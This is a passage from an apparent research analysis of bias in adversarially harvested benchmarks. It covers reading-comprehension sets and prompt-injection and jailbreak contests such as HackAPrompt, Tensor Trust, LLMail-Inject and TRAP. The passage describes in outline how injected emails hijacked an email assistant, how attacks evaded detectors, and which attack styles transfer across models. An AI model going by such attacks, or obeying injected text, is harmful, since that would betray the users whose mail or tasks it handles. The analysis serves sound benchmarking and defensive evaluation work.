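RoBERTa leads BERT by 2.5 points on BiDAF's set, which is a neutral test for the two. That lead grows to 6.9 points on BERT's set, and BERT leads by 1.2 points on RoBERTa's set. The 1.2-point difference is about the size of the usual variation between training runs, but Bartolo and colleagues found the same reversal after training both models on all the data, including the adversarial questions. They suggest that each type of model may have its own weaknesses.

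In a randomised version of this experiment, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021, *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*) randomly assigned workers to write questions that would fool BERT, questions that would fool ELECTRA, or ordinary questions with no model involved. All three groups worked from the same passages. On an ordinary test, BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA all scored between 73% and 74%. On the questions that had fooled ELECTRA, RoBERTa scored 49% and BERT 23%, while ELECTRA scored 0% because the set contained only questions it had got wrong.

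The comparison is fairer with new copies of all three models, which the researchers trained on a smaller sample of the same data. The new ELECTRA beat the new BERT by 72% to 67% on the ordinary test, but lost by 26% to 37% on the questions that had fooled the original ELECTRA. The exact figures should be treated with some caution, because the matching table for BERT's questions repeats several figures for BERT and ELECTRA to the decimal, which looks like a copying error. The direction of the change is what we would expect from the formula for source bias.

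This study also lets us separate adaptation from filtering, because the researchers kept the questions that failed to fool the model. About 13% of questions began with "when" if workers wrote without a model, compared with 9% of all questions written to fool BERT and 4% of those that succeeded. The first drop reflects a change in what workers wrote, and the second comes from keeping only the successes. Questions about dates followed the same pattern with ELECTRA, falling from about 15% to 11% and then to 6%. Kaushik and colleagues suspect that the models were good at dates and that workers noticed and switched to other topics.

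### The dispute over adversarial test sets

Bowman and Dahl consider it a serious flaw to lose questions that a model can already answer, because a reading test should cover the full range of skills that reading requires. If the source model handles dates well, a set of its failures will contain few questions about dates, and a new model that handles dates very badly will lose almost no points. They conclude that collecting a model's failures is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for building a useful benchmark.

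Bowman and Dahl also worry that a new model could beat the source model on such a benchmark by making different mistakes rather than fewer, since the questions that would expose the new mistakes aren't in the set. A developer could exploit this by avoiding the data that the source model was trained on, so that the two models' errors overlap less. The leaderboard would then show progress where there was none. In the extreme case, they note, one could give any imperfect model a test made up entirely of its own errors, so that even a model that is right 98% of the time would score zero.

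Bowman was also one of the four researchers who wrote the study that used 18 source models, so the argument and the strongest evidence for it are not fully independent. But the other results don't depend on him, and the researchers who reported them include Bartolo and Kiela, who helped develop adversarial data collection.

Supporters of adversarial construction can reply that it produces the hard questions that builders want. Phang and colleagues found that stronger source models produced tests that were harder for nearly every model. The table above shows the same pattern, with BiDAF doing even worse on the questions that fooled RoBERTa than on those that fooled an earlier copy of BiDAF. A strong source model therefore seems to lead people to questions that are difficult in general. Phang and colleagues think adversarial construction can work if builders take care over coverage and labels.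 They recommend testing a wide range of models on such a set and not using the source model's score to judge how hard it is.

But a test can be harder for everyone and still be unfair to one model. In the first hand-counted case above, harvesting attacks from A raised both agents' attack success rates, but A's rose far more. Some of the added difficulty in the language tests also came from the questions themselves. In AdversarialQA, other people could answer 88% of the questions that fooled BiDAF but only 83% of those that fooled RoBERTa. Even after the unanswerable questions were removed, human scores fell as the source model got stronger.

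Bowman and Dahl instead prefer an ordinary test with better questions, more careful labels and enough examples to detect small differences. Detecting an improvement from 98% to 98.1% takes about a hundred times as many questions as detecting one from 80% to 81%. They admit that such a test would be expensive, and estimate that 500,000 questions with ten labels each would cost over $1 million. Injection tests also need many examples to detect small differences, since most attacks on a good model fail. Bowman and Dahl still see a use for adversarial competitions, in which people attack several systems to measure how hard each one is to beat.

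*Models in the Loop* (Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues, 2021), a later study by some of the same researchers, acknowledges the criticism that results are sensitive to the source model. Workers in this study fooled a version of ELECTRA that had extra training on adversarial questions in only 1.9% of their attempts, compared with 8.8% for RoBERTa in earlier work. A confirmed success took about 81 minutes. The paper attributes the lower success rate to both a more robust model and stricter checking of the questions, which suggests that some of the earlier "successes" were not real mistakes by the model.

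### What carries over to prompt injection

The doubtful labels in the language benchmarks correspond to disputes over whether an injection succeeded. An agent might start on the attacker's task and then stop, or mention the injected text so vaguely that one judge counts the attack as hidden and another doesn't. If the language results carry over to prompt injection, sets harvested from the most robust models will contain the largest share of disputed successes. Testers could check for this by having several judges score every attack they keep.

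The disadvantage may also extend to models related to the one that people attacked. In the filtering study, it affected separately trained copies with the same pretrained base. Vendors often build several products, or successive versions of one product, on a common base, so a set harvested from one could disadvantage the others too. Bartolo and colleagues' results with retrained copies suggest that the effect would be weaker than for the source model.

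Noise near chance doesn't affect injection tests in the same way. A language model can get a multiple-choice question right by guessing, but an agent rarely carries out an attacker's specific instruction by accident. Injection scores can therefore range from 0% to 100%. For the same reason, injection testing has no equivalent of RoBERTa's below-chance score on ANLI, which revealed the selection even without knowledge of how the builders had collected the questions.

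Adaptation is probably a much larger factor in prompt injection than in these benchmarks. AFLite involves no adaptation, and the workers who wrote questions in Kaushik and colleagues' experiment earned a bonus of only 15 cents for each question that fooled the model. Participants in the Gray Swan competition could win far larger prizes. We expect their attacks to fit the source model more closely than any filtered set does, but we can't estimate how much more closely from the language experiments.

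Language researchers could also compare the models on the full test, before filtering. Injection testers rarely have such a baseline, because attackers usually tailor their attempts, including the failed ones, to particular models.

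## Attack sets harvested from one or two systems

Three public collections of injection attacks come from contests in which people attacked one to three models, so they are closer than most collections to the case of a single source model. The two older ones date from 2023 and contain direct injections.

HackAPrompt was a competition to make a language model abandon its assigned job and output a fixed phrase or a hidden key. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) reports that more than 2,800 people took part. They could attack OpenAI's GPT-3 and ChatGPT or Google's FLAN-T5-XXL. An attack on ChatGPT earned double points, and the best entry against FLAN-T5 won a separate prize. GPT-3 carried no bonus and received only a tenth of the 560,161 practice attempts. The success rate was 7% or 8% for all three models, so those attempts include nearly 20,000 successes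 each against ChatGPT and FLAN-T5 but only about 4,100 against GPT-3. The mix of attacks in a set harvested from these attempts would therefore depend largely on the prizes.

Schulhoff and colleagues later reran samples of the successful prompts on six models. Attacks harvested from ChatGPT did poorly on ChatGPT, largely because OpenAI had updated it since the contest. FLAN-T5 is a downloadable model that had not changed, yet almost 10% of its attacks failed the second time. All of those failures came from a challenge that generates a new secret key on each run. A low success rate on a rerun can therefore reflect a changed model as well as luck.

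*Tensor Trust* (Toyer, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) presents two benchmarks built from an online game. Each player writes a prompt that should make a model grant access to a pretend bank account only to someone who enters a secret code, and tries to break into other players' accounts. The conference version (2024) specifies that players had aimed every attack behind the benchmarks at GPT-3.5 Turbo. The researchers then paired attacks with defences at random and kept a pair only if the attack succeeded on at least two of three reference models: GPT-3.5 Turbo, Anthropic's Claude Instant 1.2 and Google's PaLM 2. After a manual check, the larger benchmark had 775 pairs.

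On that benchmark, the attack success rate was 82% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 54% for Claude Instant and 90% for PaLM 2. The selection rule accounts for much of this. If every pair succeeds against at least two of the three models, the average success rate must be at least 67%, however robust the models are. The actual average was 75%. Toyer and colleagues attribute the three models' poor results to the filter, and they grey out those rows in their full results for that reason. In effect, they warn against ranking the reference models with the other six, although they don't adjust the scores.

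A second filter favoured the reference models. The researchers kept only defences under which at least two of the same three models accepted the correct code. Those three models then accepted it 78% to 89% of the time, while Meta's Llama 2 7B accepted it only 19% of the time. Attacks on Llama 2 7B also had a low success rate, 34%, partly because it refused to follow most instructions of any kind.

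GPT-4 had the best result, at 16%. Toyer and colleagues suggest that it follows instructions the way GPT-3.5 does but resists GPT-3.5's known weaknesses. Similarly, Schulhoff and colleagues found that attacks harvested from GPT-3 worked better on GPT-4 than attacks harvested from ChatGPT did. They suspect that OpenAI had fixed weaknesses it knew about in ChatGPT. The language benchmarks suggested that a harvested set would disadvantage close relatives of the source model, but these two results suggest that a later model from the same vendor can benefit if the vendor has already seen the attacks.

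### The LLMail-Inject challenge

The third collection, *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025), consists of indirect injections. It comes from a public challenge in which 839 people made 461,640 attempts to hijack a simulated email assistant. Participants wrote emails that the assistant might read while carrying out a user's request, and tried to make it send a specified message to a specified address. In one of the four scenarios, the message also had to contain a profit forecast from another email.

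Participants attacked two models, Microsoft's open-weight Phi-3-medium and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. Each model ran with one of five defences. Spotlighting marks the untrusted text and tells the model not to follow instructions in it. Prompt Shield, a Microsoft product, classifies text as an injection or not. TaskTracker checks a model's internal activity for signs that outside text has diverted it from its task. The fourth defence asks a language model to judge whether the email contains an injection, and the fifth combines the other four. The first phase had 40 systems to attack, one for each combination of four scenarios, two models and five defences.

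The participants knew which defence they faced, and failed attempts carried no penalty. They couldn't see the assistant's reply, but after each attempt the website showed them whether the assistant had retrieved the email, whether the defence had flagged it, and whether the assistant had called the email tool with the right details. This feedback let them adapt to the defence as well as to the model. Teams that succeeded had first made an average of 89 attempts against Prompt Shield, 159 against TaskTracker and 506 against the language-model judge.

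The attacks also depended on the target model. Abdelnabi and colleagues report that Phi-3 was vulnerable to direct instructions, while attacks on GPT-4o-mini had to seem to fit the user's task.

An attempt counted as a success only if it passed every stage. The table below splits the first phase's submissions by whether a defence flagged them. It leaves out about 9,000 emails that the assistant never retrieved.

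| Phase 1 submissions | Not flagged | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved by the assistant | 180,000 | 183,000 |
| Made the model call the email tool | 7,200 (4%) | 34,000 (19%) |
| Also had the right recipient and content | 3,000 (1.7%) | 21,400 (12%) |

The emails that defences flagged were much better at hijacking the model than the unflagged ones. Part of the gap arises because spotlighting never flags anything, so every attempt against it counts as unflagged, including those it prevented from working. But Abdelnabi and colleagues also see a trade-off between escaping detection and controlling the model.

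This trade-off affects which attacks end up in a harvested set. About 24,400 submissions made the model produce exactly the email the attacker wanted, but defences flagged 88% of them. A set limited to end-to-end successes excludes the flagged ones. The published data include both a subset of about 29,000 prompts that triggered the email tool, whether or not a defence caught them, and a subset of about 3,000 that also escaped detection.

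In a second phase in spring 2025, the organisers strengthened the defences, and nobody beat GPT-4o-mini when all of them protected it. A set of end-to-end successes harvested from that phase therefore contains no attacks from its most robust system.

### Replaying the attacks on newer models

After the contest, Abdelnabi and colleagues ran the collected attacks unchanged on four models that had not been part of it. The attack success rate was 58% on GPT-4o, 47% on GPT-5 mini, about 22% on GPT-5 with high reasoning, and 32% on Meta SecAlign 70B, which Meta trained specifically to resist prompt injection.

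Old attacks therefore still work on models their writers did not have in mind. The patterns behind them also remain useful to attackers. When the researchers had GPT-5.4 write 500 new attacks from a list of techniques drawn from the contest, 18% worked on GPT-5.4-mini and 2% on GPT-5.2.

Abdelnabi and colleagues contrast the replay with earlier benchmarks, in which attacks succeeded less than 5% of the time against SecAlign and at most 0.2% of the time against GPT-5. Selection probably explains some of the difference. Earlier benchmarks mostly contain templates that researchers wrote in advance, many of which may never have worked on any system. In the first phase of the contest, only about 11% of submissions triggered the email tool. The 58% success rate on GPT-4o is hard to explain unless the replay mainly used attacks that had already worked on Phi-3 or GPT-4o-mini.

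The replay does not give a fair ranking of the four models, even though none of them was a source model. The earlier formula shows why. For two models $q$ and $r$ that had no part in the harvest, the expected gap is

$$\text{score}_q - \text{score}_r = (\mu_q - \mu_r) + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(p_s, p_q) - \mathrm{Cov}(p_s, p_r)}{\mu_s}$$

The second term is zero only if both models share the source's weaknesses to the same degree. GPT-4o is a larger relative of GPT-4o-mini, so attacks fitted to the smaller model may work unusually well on the larger one. SecAlign comes from another vendor and may share fewer of those weaknesses. But the results from 2023 suggest that OpenAI could have trained its later models against attacks like these. We can't tell from the four scores how large either effect is. The set also lacks attacks that exploit weaknesses found only in GPT-5 or SecAlign, because nobody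 was looking for them.

The models also didn't all run under the same conditions. For GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini, the researchers presented the emails as tool output, because those models are trained to give such text less authority than the user's instructions. Such changes in setup can matter as much as the choice of model. When the researchers moved the same attacks from the email assistant to a simple coding agent, GPT-4o's attack success rate fell from 58% to 37%, a 21-point drop that is larger than the gap between any two neighbours in the ranking. Abdelnabi and colleagues call their model comparisons "descriptive rather than causal".

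### A second replay with much lower rates

*CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026) replayed attacks from the same contest and got very different results. Russinovich, who also co-authored the LLMail-Inject paper, was testing a new defence that alters a model's internal activity as it reads outside text. He took the 2,018 distinct texts that had succeeded end to end and ran each one in every scenario it had beaten, 2,052 runs in all.

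Without the new defence, 128 of the 2,052 runs (6.2%) succeeded on gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and 117 of 1,537 (7.6%) succeeded on Alibaba's Qwen3-30B. With the defence, none succeeded on either model. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because more than nine in ten runs already failed without the defence. Russinovich acknowledges that a replay cannot show how well the defence would work against people adapting to it.

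There are several likely reasons why these rates are so far below the 22% to 58% in the other replay:

- **The success criterion.** Abdelnabi and colleagues counted any unauthorised tool call, while Russinovich required the exact recipient and content. In the first phase of the contest, about 59% of the submissions that triggered the tool also got both details right, so this difference could cut a rate by nearly half.
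- **The subset.** Russinovich used only attacks that had escaped the contest's defences. The larger subset of tool-triggering prompts also includes the ones that defences caught, which tended to control the model better.
- **The assistant's instructions.** Russinovich kept the contest's own prompts, which warn the model not to follow instructions in emails. When he removed the warnings in a sample of 256 runs, the success rate on gpt-oss-20b rose from 7% to 25%.
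- **The models.** No model appears in both replays, and some of the difference may simply reflect how robust each one is.

The second replay also provides real data for the kind of count made earlier with invented numbers. Neither gpt-oss-20b nor Qwen3-30B influenced the contest's attacks, and both were tested on the same 1,537 runs. Of these, 105 succeeded on gpt-oss-20b, 117 on Qwen3-30B and 62 on both. The table shows what harvesting the successes from either model would produce.

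| Runs counted | gpt-oss-20b | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,537 | 6.8% | 7.6% |
| The 105 that succeeded on gpt-oss-20b | 100% | 59% |
| The 117 that succeeded on Qwen3-30B | 53% | 100% |

Over all the runs, the models are less than one percentage point apart. After harvesting, the source model looks worse by 41 or 47 points. These gaps use the recorded 100% rather than a rerun, so chance successes may account for part of them. The bias is large even though the two models share many weaknesses. If success on one were unrelated to success on the other, only about 8 attacks would have worked on both.

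### Selection against a defence

In Russinovich's replay, between 90% and 97% of the successes on each model came from texts that imitate the format of a conversation or a tool call. Attacks designed mainly to evade detectors made up most of the set, but only about 0.4% of them worked on the new models. They were in the set because they had evaded a detector, and neither new model had one.

The general formula can account for a detector that checks each attack before it can affect the source model. Let $d(a)$ be the chance that attack $a$ gets past the detector. The attack then enters the harvested set with probability $d(a)\,p_s(a)$ instead of $p_s(a)$. If attacks that get past the detector are less likely to work on other models, the detector lowers the transfer rate even though neither model has changed.

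For example, suppose 100 blunt attacks always work on both model A and model B, and 20 subtle ones always work on A, but only 4 of those work on B. If testers attack A without a detector, they keep all 120 attacks, and 87% of them work on B. If a detector stops every blunt attack, they keep only the 20 subtle ones, and 20% of them work on B. A buyer might conclude from the 20% figure that B is far more robust than A, even though 104 of the 120 attacks that break A also break B.

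In the contest's own records, the rate of transfer between models varied widely with the defence. Teams sometimes submitted an identical email against both Phi-3 and GPT-4o-mini, with the same defence in place. Russinovich counted how often an attack that had succeeded on one model also succeeded on the other. The rate was 14.3% (44 of 307) across all the defences, 4.5% (4 of 88) with spotlighting, and 38.9% (14 of 36) with the language-model judge.

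An email that worked on both models counts twice, once in each direction, so the 44 successes come from 22 emails. If the successes for each defence were counted the same way, 2 of 86 emails worked on both models with spotlighting and 7 of 29 with the judge. A difference that large is unlikely to be chance alone, but the teams chose which emails to resubmit and may have chosen differently depending on the defence.

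The way the defences work may explain this. The judge is separate from the model that reads the email, so a text that has got past the judge once will probably do so again, and then only has to work on the second model. Spotlighting changes what the model reads, so an attack has to suit the way that model handles the marked text. Abdelnabi and colleagues found that almost no attacks succeeded against Phi-3 with spotlighting when it had many emails to read, possibly because the model couldn't process the complicated formatting. If so, an attack that beat GPT-4o-mini under those conditions would fail on Phi-3 for reasons that have little to do with security.

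Comparisons between defences can have the same bias as comparisons between models. Abdelnabi and colleagues ran several detectors on every attack that had triggered the email tool, whether or not a defence had caught it at the time. The table gives the share of these attacks that each detector caught.

| Detector | Phase 1 attacks | Phase 2 attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Shield, original version | 60% | 43% |
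| Prompt Shield, updated version | 68% | 49% |
| TaskTracker using Phi-3 | 76% | 90% |
| TaskTracker using Phi-3.5 | 95% | 99% |
| TaskTracker using Phi-4 | 88% | 99.8% |
| Language-model judge | 99% | 97% |

TaskTracker's Phi-3.5 version caught 95% of the first phase's attacks and its Phi-3 version caught 76%, and the researchers conclude from this that TaskTracker benefits from newer models. Some of that 19-point gap may be source bias, because the researchers introduced the newer versions only in the second phase, so participants in the first could adapt only to the older one. The second phase gives a fairer comparison because participants faced all three versions. The newer two still led by about ten points, so most of their advantage is probably real.

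The Prompt Shield results are harder to interpret. The updated version did 19 points worse on the second phase's attacks, which people had written while it was in use, than on the first phase's. The original version did 18 points worse on the same attacks, so the drop isn't clear evidence of adaptation to the updated version. Either the two versions share weaknesses that participants learned to exploit, or the attacks had become harder to detect in general.

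## How attacks from one model fare on the others

Russinovich's counts cover only two models. To compare more, researchers usually arrange the results in a *transfer matrix*, with one row for each source model and one column for each target model. Each cell contains a transfer rate, which is the share of attacks harvested from the row's model that succeed on the column's model. The diagonal cells contain the rerun rates, since their source and target are the same model.

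### How source bias looks in a transfer matrix

Suppose testers try one pool of attacks on models A, B and C, and the attacks succeed 2%, 3% and 6% of the time. The testers harvest a set from each model and run all three sets on all three models. The results, again invented, might look like this:

| Attacks harvested from | Run on A | Run on B | Run on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 30% | 45% |
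| B | 20% | 60% | 40% |
| C | 15% | 20% | 65% |

In A's column, 70% of the attacks found by breaking A succeed, but only 20% of B's and 15% of C's do. Source bias produces this pattern, in which a model's own attacks succeed against it much more often than the other models' attacks do. A's attacks might also be stronger in general, which we can check on a third model. On C, A's attacks succeed 45% of the time and B's 40%, so A's are slightly stronger, but not by nearly enough to explain the gap between 70% and 20% on A.

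The earlier formula gives a way to measure the bias from four cells. Let $T_{AB}$ be the share of A's harvest that succeeds on B, let $b_A$ be the source bias when testers compare A with B on A's harvest, and let $b_B$ be the bias when they use B's harvest. The gap on A's harvest is $(\mu_A - \mu_B) + b_A$, and the gap on B's harvest is $(\mu_B - \mu_A) + b_B$. If we add the two gaps, the real difference in robustness cancels out:

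$$(T_{AA} - T_{AB}) + (T_{BB} - T_{BA}) = b_A + b_B$$

For A and B in the table, the total is 40 + 40 = 80 percentage points, although the two models are really only one point apart. The calculation requires both harvests to come from the same attempt pool and the diagonal values to come from real reruns, because a recorded 100% would include lucky successes and inflate the total.

### What the diagonals show

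*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) includes a transfer matrix for Agent Red Teaming (ART), the earlier Gray Swan contest whose benchmark Anthropic has since retired. Over about a month in spring 2025, almost 2,000 people made roughly 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in 44 scenarios, using both direct and indirect injections. The organisers passed the successful attacks through a stricter judge and sampled up to five for each pair of model and scenario. They ran the resulting 4,700 attacks, of a possible 4,840, on 19 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which nobody had attacked in the contest.

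In ART's matrix, attacks succeed most often against the model they were collected from, as we would expect from source bias. Zou reports that they transfer to other models at rates of 15% to 50%, depending on the model. Models from the same vendor, such as Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, tended to be vulnerable to the same attacks.

The organisers' replay method may have raised the values on ART's diagonal. Some attacks were conversations with several turns. In a replay, the target model received the recorded conversation, including the source model's earlier replies, and continued from the agent's final turn. On the diagonal, those replies were the target's own and might already have contained concessions, while elsewhere they came from a different model. We expect this to favour the diagonal, but we don't know by how much.

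Every attack in the newer Indirect Prompt Injection Arena had a single turn. Dziemian and colleagues ran the 2,679 kept attacks once each on the 13 competition models and two others, leaving out the computer-use attacks for models that can't process images. About 67 of the attacks (2.5%) worked on Claude Opus 4.5. These included at least half of the 44 attacks harvested from Opus, which worked on it again, so at most 45 of the other 2,635 attacks (1.7%) succeeded.

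Not all of the difference between 50% and 1.7% is source bias, because the attacks that broke Opus also did well on every other model. Comparing models on the same attacks controls for this. On attacks harvested from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 or Grok 4, Opus was the safest model by a wide margin. Only 1% to 5% of them worked on Opus, while more than 10% worked on each of the other targets. Of the attacks harvested from Opus itself, at least 50% worked on Opus and 44% to 81% worked on the other models, so the most robust model in the contest did worse than at least one rival. With 44 attacks run once each, a rate near 50% has a standard error of about 7.5 percentage points, so Opus's exact rank on this set is uncertain, but the loss of such a large lead is much harder to attribute to chance.

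Weaker models leave less room for such an excess. Dziemian and colleagues describe the rerun rates of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Amazon's Nova 1 Premier and Qwen3 VL as similar to those of the Claude and GPT families. However, 53% of the whole set worked on Qwen3 VL, so its rerun rate may not be much higher than the success rates of other models' attacks on it. This fits the general formula, in which the bias is divided by the source's success rate and so tends to be largest for robust models.

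None of these contests separates filtering from adaptation. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, measured something close to filtering alone, though with jailbreaks instead of injections. An earlier project had pretrained small models on 25 datasets, three times on each, changing only the random seed. Chang, Kuo and colleagues made two copies of each of these 75 models, gave every copy the same safety training, and ran 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times on each of the resulting 150 models.

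For each pair of models, the researchers selected the 10% of prompts that worked most often on the first model. They used half of the runs to select the prompts and the other half to score the first model, so that luck in the selection could not affect its score. When the second model came from the same pretraining run, the selected prompts worked almost exactly as often on it as on the first. The prompts worked about 7% less often, in relative terms, when the second model came from a new run on the same data, and about 8% less often when the data also differed.

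This source bias is small, but the models were very similar and nobody had adapted the prompts to any of them. We expect larger differences between products from competing vendors. The results also suggest why models in the same family resembled each other in ART, since products built on the same pretrained model may share nearly all their weaknesses. Results for individual attacks varied much more across models than the averages did. Of 91 jailbreak templates, the one that worked best on one model also worked best on a second in 67% of pairs from the same pretraining run, but in only 27% of pairs from different runs on the same data.

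Fitting attacks closely to the source model can have a much larger effect. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) tested GCG, an algorithm that uses a model's internal calculations to search for a string of characters that makes it comply. The researchers fitted strings to Alibaba's small Qwen3-4B model and ran them unchanged on seven other models. They fitted some strings to a single task and meant others, called universal, to work on many.

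| Model | Single-task strings | Universal strings |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (source) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | below 2% | below 2% |

The single-task strings did better on the source model, Qwen3-4B, and worse on Qwen3-32B and Gemini, so a closer fit to the source went with poorer transfer. The rates on Qwen3-4B are somewhat inflated because all 20 combinations of task and attack in the test had already worked on it at least some of the time.

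### Why attacks on robust models transfer better

Attacks often transfer better from one model to another than in the reverse direction. In the Arena, 44% to 81% of the attacks that broke Opus also worked on each of the other models, but 0% of those that broke Qwen3 VL worked on Opus. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks which overcome strong safety training exploit more fundamental weaknesses in how models follow instructions, while attacks on weak models rely on simpler strategies. Dziemian warns that anyone who can break the most robust model can probably break the others.

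Other researchers have found the same pattern. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) reports that 92% of attempts using templates found on a 70-billion-parameter model succeeded within four tries on an 8-billion-parameter one, while transfer to a 120-billion-parameter model was much weaker. The paper therefore recommends using large models as targets when searching for attacks. ART's organisers suggest using transferability as a measure of an attack's strength.

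But a lopsided matrix doesn't require two kinds of weakness. Suppose testers run one pool of attacks on both A and B. Let $N_A$ be the number that break A, $N_B$ the number that break B, and $N_{AB}$ the number that break both. The two transfer rates are then

$$T_{AB} = \frac{N_{AB}}{N_A} \qquad T_{BA} = \frac{N_{AB}}{N_B} \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{T_{AB}}{T_{BA}} = \frac{N_B}{N_A}$$

Both transfer rates count the attacks that work on both models, but they divide by different totals. If B breaks three times as often as A, attacks from A will transfer to B at three times the rate that attacks from B transfer to A, whatever the attacks exploit. The ratio also holds on average when attacks succeed only some of the time, with $\mu_B/\mu_A$ in place of $N_B/N_A$. In the invented table above, 45% of A's attacks work on C and 15% of C's work on A. This threefold difference matches their true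 break rates, which are 2% for A and 6% for C.

The TRAP benchmark lets us check this on real injections because every model faced the same attacks. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (Korgul, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses 18 everyday tasks on copies of six popular websites, including Gmail, Amazon and LinkedIn. Each task is combined with 35 injections, one for every pairing of seven persuasion techniques with five ways of manipulating a language model. An attack succeeds if the agent clicks a planted button or link. Nobody revised the resulting 630 attacks in response to what a particular model did.

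GPT-5 was the most robust of the six models, with an attack success rate of 13%, and DeepSeek-R1 was the least robust, with 43%. Of the 80 attacks that broke GPT-5, 71 (88.8%) also broke DeepSeek-R1. Because many more attacks broke DeepSeek-R1 (273), those same 71 were only 26.0% of its total.

The same arithmetic accounts for every one of the 15 pairs of models in TRAP. We can work out each model's number of successes from the published transfer rates, and the six numbers add up to 948, the total that Korgul and colleagues report. The average transfer rate falls steadily as that number rises:

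| Source model | Successful attacks out of 630 | Average transfer to the other five |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80 | 82.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 104 | 70.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 128 | 68.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 171 | 55.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 192 | 51.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 273 | 39.1% |

Korgul and colleagues conclude that attacks that break the strongest model are roughly a subset of those that break weaker ones. The asymmetry in transfer can't support this claim, because the ratio between the transfer rates in the two directions is the same however much the successful attacks overlap. The next table compares the real results for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 with two extreme cases.

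| Overlap between the two models' successes | GPT-5's attacks on DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1's attacks on GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| No relation | 43% | 13% |
| Observed | 88.8% | 26.0% |
| Everything that breaks GPT-5 also breaks DeepSeek-R1 | 100% | 29% |

In each row, the first rate is about 3.4 times the second. Attacks from GPT-5 would seem to transfer much better even if the two models shared no more weaknesses than expected by chance. The evidence for shared weaknesses is how high the rates are. If success on one model were unrelated to success on the other, 43% of GPT-5's attacks would work on DeepSeek-R1, but 88.8% do, which is a large overlap. Korgul and colleagues' description of a rough subset is therefore fair for this pair, but it doesn't follow that the attacks in the subset exploit deeper flaws.

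Llama 4 Maverick is a useful test of that idea. Its attack success rate of 17% was the second lowest, and the attacks that broke it had the second-highest average transfer rate. But it completed only 22% of ordinary tasks when not under attack, compared with 89% for GPT-5. It may have resisted many attacks because it was too poor an agent to reach the button, so the attacks that succeeded did not necessarily overcome strong safety training. They still transferred well, as we would expect for any model that rarely breaks.

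*The Trojan Example* (2025) describes a similar case with jailbreaks, except that they transferred better from a weaker model to a stronger one, the reverse of the usual direction. Prompts optimised on stronger models such as GPT-4o worked only 17% of the time on the small Llama 3 8B, whereas prompts optimised on Llama 3 8B worked 93% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The small model did not refuse the prompts from stronger models, but it couldn't decode the disguised requests in them. Prompts that worked on it had to be simple, and stronger models could follow those too.

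Seventy-seven of the 80 attacks that broke GPT-5 used a button instead of a link, and buttons worked better on every model. When the researchers put the same 35 injections in both forms in a single email task, the buttons succeeded 46% of the time on Claude Sonnet 3.7 and the links 6%. Much of the transfer from GPT-5 may therefore come from agents' general tendency to click buttons, which is a shared weakness but not obviously a deep one.

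In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (2025), Angell, Brinkmann and He measured transfer in a way that does not depend on how often either model breaks. They ran 10,329 jailbreaks ten times each on 20 open-weight models. For every pair of models, they measured how well an attack's average score on one predicted whether it would succeed at least once on the other, then averaged the two directions. The predictions were consistently good for pairs that represent harmless text in similar ways, and ranged from good to poor for less similar pairs.

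The researchers also trained some models to imitate another model's answers to harmless requests. Attacks developed on the imitators worked better on the original model after this training, which suggests that similarity causes transfer. In this account, an attack transfers well if it is strong and the two models are alike. Angell and colleagues attribute jailbreaks to a fundamental flaw in how models represent text, and they don't limit this explanation to attacks on robust models.

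### Why competitions fit the ratio only loosely

Differences in base rates can't explain all of the asymmetry in the Arena. Opus had an attack success rate of 0.5% in the live competition, and the highest rate for any model was 8.5%, so Qwen3 VL broke at most 17 times as often as Opus. At least 44% of the attacks harvested from Opus worked on Qwen3 VL. If both sets had come from one shared pool, at least 2.6% of the 276 attacks harvested from Qwen3 VL, or about seven, should have worked on Opus. The reported rate was 0%, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

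Attacks on robust models might exploit deeper flaws, and the missing successes are better evidence for this than the asymmetry. But the ratio depends on a shared pool of attacks, and in a competition each model has its own. Attackers could stop as soon as a simple trick worked on Qwen3 VL, but had to keep refining their attacks on Opus. The attacks harvested from Opus may transfer well because people put more work into them. Nobody tested Qwen3 VL with the attacks that failed on Opus, so we can't tell how many would have worked there.

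The harvests also come from different scenarios. Participants broke Opus in only 13 of the 37 main scenarios, but broke Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.1 in all of them. The Opus attacks therefore come mostly from scenarios that were probably easier, where even an ordinary attack might work on many models. The limit of nine attacks per scenario spreads the weaker models' harvests more evenly across scenarios, including those where nobody broke Opus. Even if participants also broke Opus in all four pilot scenarios, at least 40% of Qwen3 VL's attacks come from scenarios where nobody did. Comparing transfer rates only within scenarios where participants broke both models would remove much of this problem.

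Chang and colleagues' results suggest that such differences matter. For 1,212 of their prompts, each combining one of 91 templates with one of 300 harmful requests, they estimated the general strength of every template and the general difficulty of every request, then subtracted both. Models that shared a pretraining run correlated more with each other than models that shared only their data, and the subtraction widened this gap from 0.21 to 0.53. Much of the agreement between separately pretrained models had therefore come from generally strong templates and generally easy requests.

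Participants also reused attacks across models. The largest group of near-identical successes in the Arena, the 63 variations on one template, came from one person and covered 21 scenarios and nine models. Attacks like these can enter the harvests of several models and reduce the source bias. The effect may be largest for robust models, since participants facing a difficult target have good reason to start with attacks that worked on other models.

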